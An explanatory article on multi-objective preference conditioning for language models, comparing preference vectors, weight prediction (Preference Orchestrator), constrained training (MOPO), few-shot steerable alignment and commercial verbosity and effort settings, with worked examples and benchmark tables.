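| MAESTRO | Harmlessness or humour, each paired with helpfulness, or two scores for summaries | Percentages that sum to 100 |

SteerLM has the longest list of attributes, but its developers normally enter the best value for each one themselves. Among the parameter methods, Panacea handled ten objectives in one model, all of them chat styles.

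Yang and colleagues point out that an extra objective adds only a few tokens to the prompt. Training is the harder part, because answers that do well on every objective get rarer as the number of objectives grows. This is probably why most teams stop at two or three.

### The developer picks the objectives

Preference vectors supplement ordinary instructions with numbers for a few qualities that the developer has chosen to score. To offer a number for citing sources, for example, the developer needs a reward model for citations and another round of training. Without that training, a user who types `citations 0.9` can't expect it to work, although MAESTRO followed a new objective to some extent when its prompt described it. The user can still write "cite your sources" instead.

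The developer also decides which qualities to combine into one score. The helpfulness score of Wang and colleagues, for example, averages ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in a narrower sense. An answer with ratings of 90, 50, 50 and 90 gets the same score as one with 70 on all four. Someone who cares most about accuracy would prefer the second answer, but can't express that preference with any direction.

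The same word can also mean different things in different models. Controllable preference optimization has a separate setting for honesty, so its "helpfulness" leaves out honesty, which Wang and colleagues' score includes. The helpfulness reward in the MAESTRO tests favours thorough, detailed answers. Users therefore have no reason to expect a number that works well in one model to work in another.

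The label "humour" doesn't guarantee that a score measures how funny an answer is. Most of the humour scores in this research come from a classifier that separates jokes from other text. One public example is Hugging Face's *humor-no-humor*, a small language model fine-tuned on a dataset of jokes and non-jokes. It separates the two well, with an F1 score, which combines missed jokes and false alarms into one number, of 0.95 out of 1. But it learned only whether a text is a joke, so a bad joke could score as high as a good one. The model's page has "More information needed" in place of descriptions of the training data and intended uses, so a developer can't check what kind of humour it learned.

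A user who puts all the weight on humour is asking for whatever the humour classifier scores highest. This may explain why a model using multi-objective control recommended a really big hat for approaching a crocodile.

### Can people state weights?

Several researchers doubt that users can specify preference weights. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean and claim that users seldom state explicit weights. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants advice on a sensitive political topic and has to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

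Both papers propose methods that remove this burden, but neither asked people to set weights to test whether it exists. There seems to be no published study in which people adjust a preference vector for a language model and then say whether the answers suit them; in the tests, a program chooses the weights.

There are still good reasons to expect trouble, which come from decision analysis, the field that helps people choose between options with several good and bad points. Analysts don't usually ask "how important is safety to you?", because the answer depends on how much safety is at stake. One standard method, swing weighting, asks about specific improvements instead. For the wasps' nest, it would go like this:

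1. Imagine an answer with the worst score on both objectives, which is 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.
2. Choose which one you would rather raise to its best score (9 for helpfulness or 10 for harmlessness), and give that improvement 100 points.
3. Give the other improvement a number of points relative to the first.

Suppose the user gives 100 points to helpfulness and 50 to harmlessness, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. Both improvements span 8 points on the scale, so one point of harmlessness is worth half a point of helpfulness. With these weights, the careful instructions score 7.0 and the bare instructions 6.7, so the user gets the careful ones.

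Now suppose the same user asks how to boil an egg, and the possible answers range from 1 to 9 for helpfulness but only from 9 to 10 for harmlessness. If a point of harmlessness is still worth half a point of helpfulness, the whole improvement in harmlessness is worth 6.25 on a scale where the whole improvement in helpfulness is worth 100. The user's values are the same as before, but because the range of scores has changed, they should specify 94% helpfulness and 6% harmlessness for this question.

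The weights in a prompt's preference vector have to be exchange rates between points on different rewards, but the user sees neither the points nor their range. People also seem to be bad at adjusting weights for the range when they can see it. In experiments published in 1993, the decision researchers Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people didn't adjust their weights properly when the range of outcomes changed.

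One remedy would be to infer the weights from people's choices between answers. If someone prefers the careful instructions to the refusal, their weight on helpfulness must be above 0.33. If they also prefer the careful instructions to the bare ones, it must be below 0.71. These two easy choices narrow the weight to a range in which the model always gives this user the same answer, and the user never has to think of a number. The weight would also stay visible, so the user could change it later. This method would work with any model that takes weights, although the range would be less clear for people whose choices are inconsistent.

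The three alternatives below go further and remove the numbers, at least by default.

### Predicting the weights from the question

Preference Orchestrator, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a small network to predict the weights from the question. Its training examples are answers that people preferred, with weights computed from each answer's reward scores r:

weight on objective k = exp( r_k / τ ) ÷ Σ exp( r_j / τ )

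The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how far the weights spread apart, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1. That is a very low value. With two objectives, the formula gives these weights:

| Gap between the two scores | Weight on the higher score | Weight on the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

If the scores are standardised, as in Rewards-in-Context, gaps of half a standard deviation are common, and many of the training weights would then fall almost entirely on one objective.

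The formula also gives the most weight to the objective on which the preferred answer scored highest, which may not be the one that mattered to people. A good answer about boiling an egg could score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for harmlessness because the topic isn't dangerous. The formula would then put 99.995% of the weight on harmlessness.

In the first of two methods, Liu and colleagues put the predicted weights into the prompt. Users can still enter their own weights, and the network supplies a default if they don't. With three equally weighted objectives on the assistant task, this model scored 0.47 for harmlessness, 1.28 for helpfulness and 1.03 for humour, compared with 0.03, 1.31 and 0.65 for Rewards-in-Context. Because the test used equal weights rather than predicted ones, it measures whether the predicted weights improved training but doesn't show that they are good defaults.

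In the second version, the model trains with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, using the weights the network outputs for each question. The user types only the question. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on UltraFeedback's four ratings and had GPT-4o judge the answers on three public benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (1 to 10) |
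|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Four reward models, equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Four reward models, predicted weights | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

The predicted weights did clearly better than equal weights. However, on two of the benchmarks, four reward models with equal weights did much worse than a single one, which is odd because the four ratings describe similar qualities. The equal-weight run may have been badly tuned, so part of the gain may not come from predicting weights.

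GPT-4o also didn't judge the answers for any particular user. The benchmarks can show that the method improves answers for a typical reader, but not that it suits someone whose taste differs from the annotators'. That person gets the annotators' trade-off unless they override it, which the second version doesn't allow.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that they say proves predicted weights are better than fixed ones, but it doesn't prove this. The theorem gives lower limits on the gap between a model's weighted reward and the best possible one. The limit is a certain positive amount for fixed weights, while for predicted weights it shrinks towards zero as the network sees more data. The gap for predicted weights could still be large, because the theorem sets no upper limit on it. The benchmark results are better evidence for the method.

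### Setting a floor during training

Agnihotri and colleagues call their method MOPO, and it takes no preference input at all. The developer picks one primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum for each of the others:

maximise P(win on the primary objective) − τ × drift, subject to P(win on each other objective) ≥ b

A "win" means people would prefer the model's answer to one from the dataset when judging on that objective alone. A threshold b of 0.6 for harmlessness means the model's answers should win 60% of harmlessness comparisons. This is easier to understand than a weight of 0.6, because people could check whether the model meets it. The method learns directly from comparisons, so it doesn't need a reward model for each objective.

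The best model for this problem gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp( ( p(y) + λ·q(y) ) / τ )

where p(y) and q(y) are the answer's chances of winning on the primary and the second objective. This is the solution for ordinary RLHF with a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the primary objective and λ on the other. The difference is in who sets λ. Training raises it when the model falls below the floor and lowers it when the model is comfortably above. If λ settles at 0.5, the result is the same as weights of 67% and 33%.

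Estimates from a limited dataset can be too optimistic, so a model that appears to meet the floor may miss it in use. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. It gives extra weight, within a limit, to the training answers that count against the model on the second objective, and requires the model to meet the floor under that weighting.

In practice nobody knows a sensible value for the floor b in advance. Agnihotri and colleagues set it during training to a fixed fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. For example, if the fraction is 0.9 and that version wins 60% of harmlessness comparisons, the next floor is 54%. This avoids a search over values of b, but the floor loses the clear meaning that made it attractive, because it now depends on the model's recent performance.

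The floor also applies to the average over all answers. Suppose the scores are those in the wasp table, there is no drift penalty, and the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 8. Always advising the user to call a pest controller meets this floor and scores 4 for helpfulness. But a model can raise its average helpfulness to 5 by giving the careful instructions two thirds of the time and refusing otherwise. Average harmlessness is then 8, and a third of users get a refusal.

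In tests on Zephyr-7B-β with three objectives, the rewards (on a normalised scale) were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | **0.39** | **0.22** | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | **0.23** |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary RLHF for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |

MOPO has the highest total score, but PARM, whose reward model takes the user's weights, has a smaller gap between its best and worst scores. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless say MOPO has the most balanced trade-off. With two objectives on phi-1.5, a much smaller model, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, against 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.02 and 0.05, so MOPO and PARM tied. Both beat Rewards-in-Context (0.23 and 0.21). The comparison was fair to the methods that take weights, since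 the two-objective table uses their scores at their best settings.

The user of a MOPO model can't ask for a different trade-off. Agnihotri and colleagues got other trade-offs by changing the threshold, which is a training setting. This may be fine for a developer who wants one good default for everybody, but it doesn't help the two people with opposite tastes who were the reason for preference vectors.

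### Inferring preferences from a few choices

The third alternative keeps the model adjustable but replaces the numbers with examples. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, ask the user to choose between pairs of answers, up to ten times, and adapt the model to those choices:

1. A network turns each choice (the preferred answer and the rejected one) into a list of numbers.
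2. The program averages these lists, so it can handle any number of choices in any order.
3. A second network turns the average into a summary of the user.
4. A reward model takes this summary along with an answer, and predicts how much this user would like it.

To train the networks, the program picks a user from the dataset, gives the model a few of that user's choices and has it predict the others. Nobody has to name the objectives or label answers for each objective.

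The team also used DPO to train a version for the language model itself. In this version, the network takes examples as input and produces multipliers that change the model's parameters for each user, so it is parameter conditioning.

In a toy test with two kinds of user, the reward model predicted choices with this accuracy:

| Choices seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
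| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

The more realistic test used UltraFeedback. Half of the simulated users always chose the answer rated more helpful, and the other half the one rated more honest. Kobalczyk and colleagues kept only pairs where these two rules disagree, so a model with no information about the user is right half the time. Given ten of a user's choices, their reward model nearly matched separate models trained for each kind of user. Directional preference alignment averages helpfulness and honesty together, so Kobalczyk and colleagues' method can separate users whom a helpfulness weight would treat alike.

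The pairs have to be ones on which people differ. If an answer is both more helpful and more honest, everyone chooses it, and the choice reveals nothing. For two kinds of user and one randomly chosen pair, Kobalczyk and colleagues work out how often the best possible guess about the user is wrong:

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The error rises from zero at ρ = −1, where every pair separates the two kinds of user, to 50% (chance) at ρ = 1, where no pair does. At ρ = 0.7, only a quarter of pairs separate them, and the error is 37%.

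By the same reasoning, the guess after several choices can be wrong only if none of the pairs was informative, and then it is wrong half the time. If a quarter of pairs are informative, the error is 12% after five choices and 3% after ten. For helpfulness and harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' data, where the two reward models disagreed on 74% of pairs, the error would be 13% after one choice and below 1% after three. These figures assume perfectly consistent users of only two kinds. Real people are less consistent and their preferences vary by degree, so they would need more choices. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that future systems could pick the most informative pairs to show.

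Their trained models followed the same pattern. A model trained on data with only 50% informative pairs did much worse than those trained with 75% or 100%.

The evidence has large gaps. All the users were simulated, and the language model (Gemma 2B) was small. Kobalczyk and colleagues judged the model by whether it assigned higher scores to the answers each user would choose, which doesn't show that it writes better answers for them.

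The user can no longer see or directly correct what the model has inferred. A person who chose three short answers because the long ones contained mistakes may end up with a model that is always brief. With a verbosity number, they could see the problem and fix it. With this method, they can only make more choices, which may not change the summary. The method also captures only differences that appeared among the users in its training data.

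### Settings in commercial assistants

Commercial assistants have mostly offered a few named levels. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting with the levels low, medium and high, and a separate setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. ChatGPT users got a choice of preset personalities, such as "Nerd" and "Listener". Anthropic introduced an effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It also had low, medium and high levels, and it affected how many tokens the model spent on a task. Later models may have different settings.

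Three levels are much coarser than a weight, but users may not lose much control. Quite different weights can lead to the same answer, and a person can guess what "low verbosity" does without knowing about reward scales.

OpenAI also stated that explicit instructions take priority over the verbosity setting when the two conflict. A request for a five-paragraph essay should therefore produce five paragraphs at any verbosity level, although the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. Research on preference vectors has mostly left open how to resolve such conflicts.

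None of these settings controls the weight on harmlessness, which is part of the trade-off that researchers study most. A developer who did let users set that weight might restrict its range so that they couldn't switch off the model's safety training.

Neither company's launch announcement explained how it trained its model to follow the settings. A verbosity setting could rely on a method like directional preference alignment, ordinary fine-tuning on short and long answers, or an instruction the provider adds to the prompt. The settings are therefore not evidence that preference-conditioned training is used commercially.
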